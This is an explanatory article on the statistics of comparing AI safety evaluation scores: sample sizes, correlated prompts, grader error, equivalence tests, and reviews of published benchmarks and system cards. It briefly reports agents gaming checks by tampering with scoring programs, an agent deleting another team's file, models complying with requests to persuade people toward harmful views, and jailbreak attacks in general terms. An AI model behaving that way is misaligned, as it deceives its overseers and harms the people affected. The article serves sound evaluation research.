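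Readers can rearrange the formula to find the smallest gap that an existing test can reliably detect. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark of how well systems route requests in twelve languages, puts this gap at about 3.42 × √(d/n) for paired verdicts, where d is the share of items on which two systems disagree and the false-positive rate is set at 1%. The benchmark's top five fine-tuned systems disagreed on an average of 3.6% of its 322 items, so the smallest detectable gap was 3.6 points, while the largest gap among the five was 2.8 points.

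For a 5% risk, the multiplier is 2.80. A and B get different verdicts on 2.4% of 1,000 prompts, so the smallest gap in flagged rates that can be reliably detected is 1.4 percentage points.

### When prompts resemble each other

These calculations treat the prompts as independent draws from a large population of possible prompts. But test builders often write a request and then reword it, translate it or put it into several role-play scenarios. If B mishandles the painkiller question, it will probably mishandle the rewordings too, so each of those failures adds less evidence than a failure on an unrelated prompt.

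Suppose nine of the 16 prompts flagged only for B are versions of the painkiller question. Counting those nine as one leaves eight independent requests flagged only for B and eight flagged only for A, which is no evidence of a gap.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective number. If a test has 200 requests with five wordings each and ρ is 0.5, its 1,000 prompts are worth about 333 independent ones. The 3,000 prompts needed for the paired comparison would become 9,000. In a comparison, ρ is the correlation of the differences between the two models' verdicts, which can be lower than the correlation of the verdicts themselves.

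*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much precision is lost when maths problems share templates. With 100 problems from 100 templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between draws. With 100 problems from ten templates, ten from each, it was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval stayed about the same width, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

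The correlation on those maths problems was about 0.74. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks from 12 software repositories, it was typically 0.034. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 randomly chosen ones, because each group was large. Miller found a similar range in Anthropic's data, where allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test but raised it by only 10% on another. Evaluators can calculate the correction from the verdicts if they know which prompts belong together.

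The usual correction, a clustered standard error, needs many groups. Qiu resampled whole templates, which works on the same principle, and with ten templates the intervals covered the true score 85% of the time. When all the coding tasks came from one repository, coverage was zero. Estimating ρ from other questions or earlier systems and using it to widen the ordinary interval brought coverage back to between 93% and 98%. This could be useful near the ceiling, where a new model has too few failures to estimate ρ well. Earlier, weaker models have more failures, although their ρ may differ.

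Grouping prompts by harm category is less of a problem. Qiu grouped the problems in a maths test by subject and difficulty, and found that ordinary intervals covered the true score 58% of the time when the mix of groups changed between draws and 99% of the time when the mix was fixed. A safety test that always contains the same share of weapons, medical and fraud prompts therefore doesn't lose precision just because prompts in a category have similar unsafe rates.

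### Several answers to the same prompt

Repeated answers to the same prompt are also correlated, so five answers to each of 1,000 prompts can't be treated as answers to 5,000 separate prompts. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each prompt first and calculating the standard error from those averages. In his example, where a model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third compared with one answer. Four cut it by half, and more repeats can't cut it by more than two-thirds.

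Near the ceiling, the benefit of collecting a second answer to each prompt depends on how the failures are spread. A second answer is as informative as a new prompt if model A has a 0.5% chance of failing on every prompt, but it adds nothing if A always fails on the same five prompts and never on the others. A small pilot that collects repeated answers to prompts that models have failed before would show which case is closer to the truth.

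Setting the tested model's temperature to 0 makes its answers more repeatable but can change what the test measures. Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer one time in ten on each of 50 prompts and never on the other 950, for an overall unsafe rate of 0.5%. At temperature 0, it could give its usual safe answer every time, and the measured unsafe rate would be 0%. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless evaluators want to know how the model behaves at that setting.

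### Ranking many models

Eight models form 28 pairs. If all eight were equally safe and evaluators tested every pair at the 5% level, they would find 1.4 false differences on average. The Holm method limits the chance of finding even one to 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of pairs, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

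The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false positives among the differences declared significant. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026) used it with McNemar's test on every pair of models. Most pairs differed significantly, but models with nearly equal scores did not.

Such tests often don't support a single ranking of the models. Ameur and colleagues use the results to give each model a rank set, the range of ranks it could hold. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models shown to be better than it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number shown to be worse.

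Suppose the judge also flags 28 answers from a third model, C, and 60 from a fourth, D. With unpaired tests and the Holm method, D is significantly worse than each of the others, and no other difference is significant.

| Model | Flags in 1,000 | Rank by score | Rank set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| B | 22 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| C | 28 | 3 | 1 to 3 |
| D | 60 | 4 | 4 |

The gap between A and C would have been significant if tested alone, with a p-value of 0.03. Someone who picked the largest gap among the top three and tested only it would have reported a difference that the full comparison doesn't support.

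Treating related prompts as independent makes false rankings more common. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks, ten from each of 40 software repositories. When they treated the tasks as independent, they found a false difference between at least two systems in 18.8% of simulations, even after correcting for multiple comparisons. Applying the Holm method to whole repositories reduced this to 3.5%.

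Rank sets can also account for grader error. If evaluators know only a range for each model's unsafe rate, they can rank one model above another only if the two ranges don't overlap. In another simulation by Ameur and colleagues, ranking systems by the midpoints of such ranges never recovered the true order in 1,000 attempts. Rank sets built from the full ranges always contained the true ranks but were less specific.

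### Showing that two models are equally safe

A p-value of 0.15 is not evidence that a new model is at least as safe as the old one. For A and B, the paired 95% interval for the gap in flagged rates runs from −0.2 to 1.8 points, so the data are compatible with no difference and also with a gap more than twice the observed one.

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the models differ by at least some margin, and checks whether the data rule this out. Evaluators set the margin at the smallest difference that would matter, then calculate a 90% interval for the gap. They call the models equivalent if the whole interval lies within that margin of zero, which is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level. For A and B, the 90% interval runs from about 0 to 1.6 points, so with a margin of one point, the test shows neither a difference nor equivalence.

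Showing that two models are equivalent takes a large test. Suppose both have A's unsafe rate of 0.5%, and the equivalence margin is 0.5 percentage points. Even with a perfect judge, an 80% chance of showing equivalence requires about 3,400 unpaired prompts per model. With the example's judge, it requires about 15,000, because a 0.5-point difference in unsafe rates produces only a 0.4-point difference in flagged rates.

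If evaluators applied the margin directly to flagged rates, a bad judge would make equivalence easier to show. For example, a judge that flags nothing gives every model the same score. Very easy prompts also make equivalence easier to show, since two models that never fail on them are equivalent there, however much they differ on other prompts.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) combines equivalence tests with two checks. A null test compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise. Positive controls are cases with a known difference, which the method should detect. In a safety test, evaluators could add answers that experts have confirmed as unsafe and see whether the judge flags them. Neither check would reveal a judge that grades one model's style more harshly than another's.

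Evaluators must set the margin before anyone sees the results, or a developer could choose one just wide enough for the model to pass. *Maya a1* (2026), a study of whether the order of options affects a model's decisions, used thresholds fixed in advance and counted a difference only if it was at least five points and had a p-value below 0.01. Near the ceiling, a five-point margin would be useless, because two models that both score above 95% cannot differ by that much. The right margin also depends on how serious the harm is, which Anthropic includes in what a safety evaluation measures. A half-point gap in how often models give slightly careless medical answers is much less serious than the same gap in how often they give working weapons instructions.

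### The steps in order

To compare A and B properly, evaluators would do the following:

1. Write down the smallest difference that matters, the number of prompts, the judges, the rubric and the threshold for "unsafe" before running the test.
2. Give both models the same prompts under the same conditions, keep the verdict for every prompt, and record which prompts are related. Conditions can matter a lot. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the computing set-up alone changed coding scores by more than the few percentage points that often separate leading models.
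3. Collect several answers to each prompt, if a pilot shows that answers vary, and average them within prompts.
4. Have several judges grade both models' answers in mixed order, and check whether the gap has the same direction under each judge.
5. Have people who don't know which model wrote each answer label every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest.
6. Calculate an interval for the gap in unsafe rates that includes both the choice of prompts and the uncertainty left by the grading. Compare it with zero and with the margin from the first step.

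The grading budget affects the last step as much as the number of prompts does. If evaluators use 1,000 prompts, with one answer to each and one judge, and label all 36 flagged answers and 100 unflagged answers from each model, the margin of error on the true one-point gap is about 1.5 points. Labelling 300 unflagged answers from each model reduces it to about 1.1. With 3,000 prompts and about 700 labels, the margin is 0.8 points, and the evaluators would detect the gap about two times in three.

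Calibrating the judge on 250 labels and comparing its flags on the two models prompt by prompt gives a margin of about 1.2 points with only 1,000 prompts. This takes less work, but it is valid only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both models.

### What to publish

Miller recommends publishing the number of questions and the standard error with every score, plus the number of groups if questions are related. For each pair of models, he recommends also publishing the difference, its standard error, a 95% interval and the correlation between the two models' question-level results. The correlation lets readers do a paired analysis without the individual verdicts. For A and B, the correlation is 0.33, which reduces the standard error of the gap from 0.59 to 0.49 points.

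Counts are even more useful near the ceiling. The four counts 6, 8, 16 and 970 fit on one line, and anyone can run the exact test on them. The two scores alone, 98.6% and 97.8%, aren't enough for the test because they don't show how many flagged prompts the models have in common.

Readers also need to know how accurate the grader is. In guidance linked to its grants for wellbeing research, Anthropic tells evaluation builders to calibrate graders against expert labels and report the agreement. It also suggests reading a sample of transcripts by hand and considering a grader model that isn't one of the models under test. When scores are near 100%, a single agreement figure isn't enough, so evaluators should publish the grader's false-alarm and detection rates for each model, along with the number of labels used to estimate them.

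Published conclusions should also stay within what the test covered. Batalis gives the example of a drug that slows the growth of two lines of lung cancer cells in the lab but may not work on other lung cancers or in a patient. A significance test can justify extending a result to more prompts from the same source, but not to other kinds of prompts.

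## Published gaps and what re-grading them has shown

Published comparisons rarely include the human labels those steps require, so readers usually can't tell how many of the flags behind a gap are correct. Researchers can find out by re-grading the answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) did this for HarmBench, the set of 400 harmful requests, using 6,642 human labels.

### People check one judge's flags

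The researchers gave 100 randomly chosen HarmBench prompts to four open-weight models: Gemma 3 1B, a 27B Gemma model, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 32B. They made each request in five ways. One was to send the plain request repeatedly, and the other four altered or disguised it to get past the models' safeguards. A judge called StrongREJECT scored the answers, and people labelled only answers it had flagged.

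The labels ran from 1 (an outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. A 3 meant the model gave some relevant information, but with major caveats or gaps. The labels measured willingness to help, so malicious code counted as harmful even if it wouldn't run. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and recruited labellers through the company Labelbox for the other 4,272. When they reviewed 90 assignments, the harmful-or-harmless verdicts agreed 95% of the time.

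Some of the paper's figures conflict. It gives the number of labels as 6,642 in most places, which matches the sum of 2,370 and 4,272, but as 6,442 in one. It also describes the 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the set and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, which reverses the percentages. The counts are more believable because the paper also reports that each step up the scale has fewer answers than the one below, so the three harmful steps could hold at most 60% of the answers, not 78%.

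People therefore confirmed only about 22% of the StrongREJECT flags they checked. In the running example, 29% of the judge's flags on model A are correct, so the example is no more pessimistic than this real case. The 22% isn't an estimate for HarmBench as a whole, though, because it depends on the mix of models and attacks in the labelled set.

### Four more judges on the same answers

The researchers then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier. They selected 2,746 of the labelled answers, half harmful and half harmless for every pairing of model and attack, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a figure caption.

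Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the answers. On plain requests, HarmBench's classifier was right on as few as 45% of Llama's answers, but on 58% of the larger Gemma model's. Each pairing of model and attack had about 137 answers on average, so each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 points.

Making the judges stricter or more lenient would not have helped much. Given one harmful and one harmless answer from Llama, JailJudge would score the harmful one higher between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Labelling mistakes are also too rare to explain the result. With 5% of labels wrong at random, a judge with 80% true accuracy would still appear right 77% of the time. Different definitions of harm could explain more of it, since the labels count heavily caveated help as harmful and some of the judges may not.

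Agreement among the four judges was a poor guide to whether they were right. On several prompts they were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. On 971 answers, or 35% of the balanced set, at most one judge was right. If their mistakes were unrelated, four judges with the same average accuracy would do this badly on only about 22% to 27% of answers, so these judges share some of their mistakes. When the other three were all wrong, a judge's accuracy fell to as low as 17%. A majority vote would have repeated many of those errors.

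The paper also proposes a smaller benchmark of the 41 prompts on which the judges did best. Their average accuracy on those is 70%. Part of that gain is luck, because the same labels were used to choose the prompts and to measure accuracy. Even if all 100 prompts were equally hard to judge, picking the best 41 this way would raise the apparent accuracy by several points.

### What the coin flip describes

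The paper concludes that LLM judges perform only slightly better than chance in adversarial safety evaluations. This result comes from contested answers, which StrongREJECT had already flagged, so it provides little evidence about a judge's accuracy on a whole test.

Suppose a second judge grades model A's 1,000 answers. The first judge flagged 14 of them, 4 unsafe and 10 safe, and the second judge flags half of each group. It passes the other 986 answers, one of which is unsafe. The second judge is right on 99.2% of all 1,000 answers, but on only 50% of a balanced set of the contested ones.

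But a comparison near the ceiling depends on those contested answers. If the second judge did equally badly on B's, its verdicts on them would be useless for deciding whether A or B is safer, despite its 99.2% accuracy.

The study can't show how many harmful answers the judges miss, because nobody labelled the answers that StrongREJECT did not flag. The researchers left them out to save labour, since most attempts end in a refusal or an irrelevant reply and one attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per prompt. The labels therefore give the share of flags that are correct, but not the detection rate or false-alarm rate that the Rogan–Gladen correction needs.

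The models are also small by 2026 standards, the four judges date from 2024, and several of the attacks produce garbled text. Judges may do better on a leading model's reply to a plain question. The researchers left out proprietary models, partly because sending them harmful requests often led to account suspensions.

### False alarms that grow with the number of attempts

Studies of attacks usually report the attack success rate, the share of prompts on which an attack gets at least one flagged answer. Every extra attempt adds another chance that the judge will wrongly flag a harmless answer. If the judge does this for one harmless answer in 10,000, an attack that makes 10,000 attempts per prompt will appear to succeed on 63% of prompts against a model that never gives a harmful answer.

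*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for the judge's false alarms by multiplying each attack's success rate by the share of its flags that people confirmed. In one comparison, on Gemma 3 1B, this moved the attack that relies on huge numbers of attempts from the highest success rate to the lowest. The change is good evidence that false alarms can decide a ranking, but the corrected order isn't reliable either. The correction ignores harmful answers that the judge missed, and it treats each success as if it rested on a single flag. If an attack gets five flagged answers on one prompt, and each independently has a 22% chance of being harmful, there is about a 70% chance that at least one is. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged answers per prompt before counting an attack as successful.

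The same problem affects model comparisons when one model gets more attempts per prompt. A model that evaluators attack 100 times per prompt will look less safe than one they attack ten times, even if both are equally safe and the judge treats them alike.

### Small tests and small changes of set-up

A year earlier, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, had looked for noise in the rest of the process. Leo Schwinn worked on both papers, so they are not independent checks. Commonly used sets of harmful prompts contained 100 to 500 items, and some studies used as few as 40. With 150 prompts and a success rate of 50%, the 95% interval runs from 42% to 58%. Beyer and colleagues also re-examined a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues and found that some of its key results would have been inconclusive if the paper had used only public datasets.

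They then ran one attack on Llama 3.1 8B several times, changing only details that careful researchers might set differently, such as the template that formats the conversation or the numerical precision of the model's weights. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Leaving out the system message, the standing instructions that come before the user's request, lowered the rate to 47%. In a separate experiment on an older Llama model, mishandling blank spaces cut the success rate by 28%.

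A model near the ceiling has no room for a 14-point swing, but its unsafe rate can still change by a large proportion. The change from 71% to 85% is 0.84 logits. If a change of set-up had the same effect in logits on a model with an unsafe rate of 1%, that rate would rise to 2.3%, and the rise would be larger than the true gap between A and B. Scores that two developers obtained with their own set-ups are therefore hard to compare, even if the same judge graded both.

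### Claude models in one system card

Comparing models within a single system card avoids some of these difficulties, because the developer runs them under the same set-up. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, covers requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It reports results with and without the system prompt from claude.ai, the company's consumer service. All figures are percentages.

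| Model | Harmless responses, no system prompt | Harmless responses, claude.ai prompt | Benign requests refused, claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67 ± 0.73 | 99.53 ± 0.08 | 0.34 ± 0.06 |
| Opus 5 | 96.34 ± 0.16 | 98.54 ± 0.14 | 0.47 ± 0.08 |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67 ± 0.15 | 99.20 ± 0.07 | 1.54 ± 0.10 |
| Fable 5 | 96.94 ± 0.21 | 99.54 ± 0.07 | 0.59 ± 0.08 |

The results include intervals but not the number of prompts or the grader's error rates. If these are ordinary 95% intervals, those for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on claude.ai are about as wide as you would get from 28,000 independent answers per model. The next table combines the intervals for each pair of models. Its last column gives the tipping point, which is the difference in false-alarm rates that would explain the whole gap if the two models were equally safe. All values are in percentage points.

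| Comparison | Gap | Margin of error | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 ahead of Fable 5.1, claude.ai | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fable 5.1 ahead of Sonnet 5, claude.ai | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Fable 5.1 ahead of Opus 5, claude.ai | 0.99 | 0.16 | 1.0 |
| Opus 5 ahead of Fable 5.1, no system prompt | 1.67 | 0.75 | 1.7 |

The gap between the two Fable models is well within its margin of error. The other three gaps exceed their margins, but some might not if many prompts are translations of one another. In the extreme case, where a model always does equally well or badly in all seven languages and the stated intervals ignore this, the margins would be 2.6 times as wide. The one-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on claude.ai would still exceed its widened margin of 0.43 points.

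The card's own results provide a rough check on its intervals. Claude Mythos 5 scores 97.09% without a system prompt, 0.15 points above Fable 5. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards. If Anthropic tested both without those safeguards, as it did for the 5.1 models, the 0.15-point difference is entirely noise. The stated intervals allow for 0.29 points, so they look about right for random error.

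Grader error is harder to rule out. On claude.ai, the grader flagged 1.46% of Opus 5's answers and 0.47% of Fable 5.1's. If all of Fable 5.1's flags were correct, about two-thirds of Opus 5's would have to be false alarms for the models to be equally safe. In the HarmBench study, people rejected an even larger share of the flags.

The models' styles also give some reason to suspect that the grader's error rates differ between them. The Opus 5 system card notes that the model's responses tend to be longer and more detailed than desirable in some conversations about reducing harm. The Fable 5.1 card describes the grading as "deliberately conservative". Without the system prompt, most of Fable 5.1's deficit came from questions about illegal substances. In one case the model declined to give an injection dose, then explained in detail how to make injecting safer. The grader flagged many answers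 for their procedural detail even though they actively discouraged drug use.

Those flags are correct under a strict rule against procedural detail, but a harm-reduction worker might consider the same answers good. If a more lenient reader rejected 31% of Fable 5.1's flags and none of Opus 5's, the 1.67-point gap would disappear.

Fable 5.1 led Opus 5 on claude.ai while also refusing fewer benign requests, so a greater readiness to refuse can't explain its lead. Without the system prompt, however, Opus 5 leads, and both leads are larger than their margins of error. Someone building a product on the bare model would therefore draw the opposite conclusion from the card to someone using the website.

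People could settle most of the doubt about false alarms by labelling the flagged answers, which would take fairly little work. If there are about 28,000 answers per model, Fable 5.1 has about 130 flags on claude.ai and Opus 5 about 410, for a total of about 540. Anthropic's policy experts did read transcripts in each area, but the card summarises their impressions without giving the share of flags they confirmed.

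### Perfect scores and long conversations

The same card has clearer examples of gaps that aren't statistically significant. On harmful requests about child safety, without a system prompt, Opus 5's harmless rate was 100% and Fable 5.1's was 99.90%, plus or minus 0.15 points. That interval extends past 100%, which suggests it was computed with the normal approximation that Bowyer and colleagues warn against, and the perfect score has no interval. The width of Fable 5.1's interval implies about 1,700 answers, of which about two would have been flagged. If Opus 5 had no flags and Fable 5.1 had two, the p-value would be 0.5, so the test doesn't show a difference between the models.

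In longer conversations about child safety, without the system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 84% of the time (± 6) and Mythos 5 did so 89% of the time (± 5). The five-point gap is smaller than its margin of error of about eight points, and Anthropic describes these results as within the margin.

A new test on influence operations, such as running networks of fake citizens online, uses 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each. For a model that behaved appropriately in 90% of the 160 conversations, the margin of error would be 4.6 points if the conversations were independent, but about 11 points if those from the same scenario had a correlation of 0.5. The new grading criteria also count partial help as harmful, so an older model's score on the previous test isn't a fair comparison. Anthropic re-ran its older models for the new card and warns that their scores differ from those in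 earlier cards because it routinely updates its tests.

Outside readers sometimes treat differences between system cards as changes in the models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a decline in Mythos 5's handling of self-harm risks as a safety regression that Anthropic reported quietly beneath a reassuring headline. The criticism of the headline may be fair whether or not the model regressed, but showing that it did requires ruling out both chance and a change in the grader's error rate.

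### Gray Swan's misuse tests

Gray Swan tests models from several developers, so differences in writing style are likely to be larger. In early December 2026, its tracker listed 54 models on two tests, one for chemical weapons and one for biological weapons. Both measure how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. The tracker's overview doesn't give intervals, the number of attempts per model or grader error rates, but one can estimate how many attempts each gap would need.

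| Comparison | Success rates | Gap, in points | Attempts per model for the gap to exceed sampling error | Tipping point, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.9% and 3.3% | 0.4 | 14,000 | 0.4 |
| Chemical, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.4% and 2.3% | 0.9 | 1,700 | 0.9 |
| Biological, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon | 2.9% and 6.2% | 3.3 | 300 | 3.4 |
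| Chemical, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon | 1.4% and 5.7% | 4.3 | 140 | 4.4 |

The attempt counts assume that attempts are independent and that each model gets a separate set. Using the same attacks on both models would usually lower the counts, and using many variations on a few attacks would raise them.

The table does not convincingly show that the 0.4-point gap between the two OpenAI models is real. Detecting a gap that small would take a very large benchmark, and a very small difference in the grader's false-alarm rates on the two models would be enough to account for it. The two models may write alike, which would make the grader's error rates on them more similar, but those rates would have to be nearly identical for a 0.4-point gap to be meaningful.

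OpenAI's lead over Gemini 4 Neon on chemical weapons looks much more reliable. It would disappear only if at least three-quarters of the flags on Neon were wrong and all the flags on Astra were right. If only 22% of flags were correct on both models, as in the HarmBench study, the success rates would be about 0.3% and 1.2%. Astra would still be ahead, but by 0.9 points instead of 4.3, so the order of the two models is more believable than the size of the gap.

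### Cheating agents and public attackers

Gray Swan's reward-hacking test measures how often an AI agent cheats on an ordinary task, for instance by tampering with the program that scores its work. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a file that another team was still using.

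Each score is an average over the 25 scenarios, so one scenario can change it by up to four points. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. An extra 7.5% of runs with cheating in a single scenario would produce that 0.3-point gap, so the gap is no basis for ranking the two models.

Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% is harder to interpret. The model might have cheated occasionally in most scenarios, which would be solid evidence that it cheats more than Astra. It could also have cheated in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23. In that case, a different set of 25 scenarios might include none like those two, or four. Publishing a score for each scenario would show which explanation is closer to the truth.

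Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, 62 points more than Astra. The margin of error on that gap would be about 19 points even if each model cheated in either every run of a scenario or none. Grader error could not plausibly explain the gap either, because the grader would have to wrongly flag about 62% of Flash's honest runs and none of Astra's.

Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to break anonymous models. In the November 2026 contest, 0.3% of attempts to break GPT-6.1 Terra succeeded, compared with 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The contest had 5.7 million attempts against 26 models, so the margin of error would be less than 0.2 points if the attempts were independent. But they came from only 4,508 people, about three-quarters of whom never broke a model.

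Even if each person counted as one observation and attacked only one model, the margin of error would be about five points, less than half of the 11.1-point gap between the best and worst models. Sampling error is therefore too small to explain that gap. For models with neighbouring ranks, the number of attackers is a better guide to the uncertainty than the number of attempts.

### Leaderboards made from public benchmarks

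Other leaderboards combine existing tests. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combined five benchmarks to compare 24 models under one standard. Developers had been choosing their own tests, and as of March 2024, evaluations of the leading models used only 12 of the 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. Standard tests make results easier to compare, but each component benchmark stays the same size.

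The Safety Index that Artificial Analysis launched on December 1, 2026 has five components. One is based on FORTRESS, a set of 1,010 expert-written adversarial prompts from Scale Labs, of which 500 are public. Automated graders answer four to seven prompt-specific yes/no questions about each response.

On such benchmarks, a model with no flags is significantly better than another only if the other has at least six. The table converts six flags into points for FORTRESS and three of the benchmarks in HELM Safety.

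| Benchmark | Prompts | Smallest significant gap below a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 6 points |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.5 points |
| FORTRESS, public prompts | 500 | 1.2 points |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 0.6 points |

These are lower limits because they apply to a single pair of models chosen in advance and are calculated as if every flag were correct. If the two models' false-alarm rates differed by as much as the gap in the table, that difference alone would be enough to produce the gap.

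The Safety Index focuses on harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out matters of judgement such as bias and manipulation. This should reduce disputes between graders, but it may also bring more models close to the ceiling. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models itself without safety classifiers, so a gap between the two kinds can reflect a filter around the model as well as the model's own behaviour. The comparison is useful for learning what an attacker could obtain, but it doesn't isolate how the models were trained to behave.

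AILuminate is the only benchmark here with a published breakdown of grading error. By Messing's figures, even unlimited prompts would leave a 1.3-point margin of error on an average safety score, so a one-point difference between AILuminate scores from different judges would be little evidence of a real difference in safety.

### Gaps too wide for a grader to explain

Some safety differences between leading models are far larger than any in these benchmarks. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, repeated an August 2025 test on newer models. The test asks models to persuade someone of harmful views, without jailbreaking them. In the first round, even the most cautious model tried to persuade in about a quarter of cases on plainly harmful topics. Among the newer models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever tried, while Gemini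 3 Pro complied with almost every request, including ones about mass murder.

A grader would have to be wrong about nearly all of one model's answers and right about nearly all of another's to produce that gap. The smaller changes in the same study need more care. The two improved models refused to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control 15% to 20% of the time, up from almost never in the earlier round. A change in the grader between rounds could explain part of that increase, unless the researchers regraded the old answers along with the new ones.

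*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from each of four models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each took under $300 to break, while attempts to break Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed. If a grader occasionally flags a harmless answer as harmful, this kind of result changes little, because one flagged answer is not a reliable attack. The main uncertainty is whether a more skilled attacker could have broken Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.
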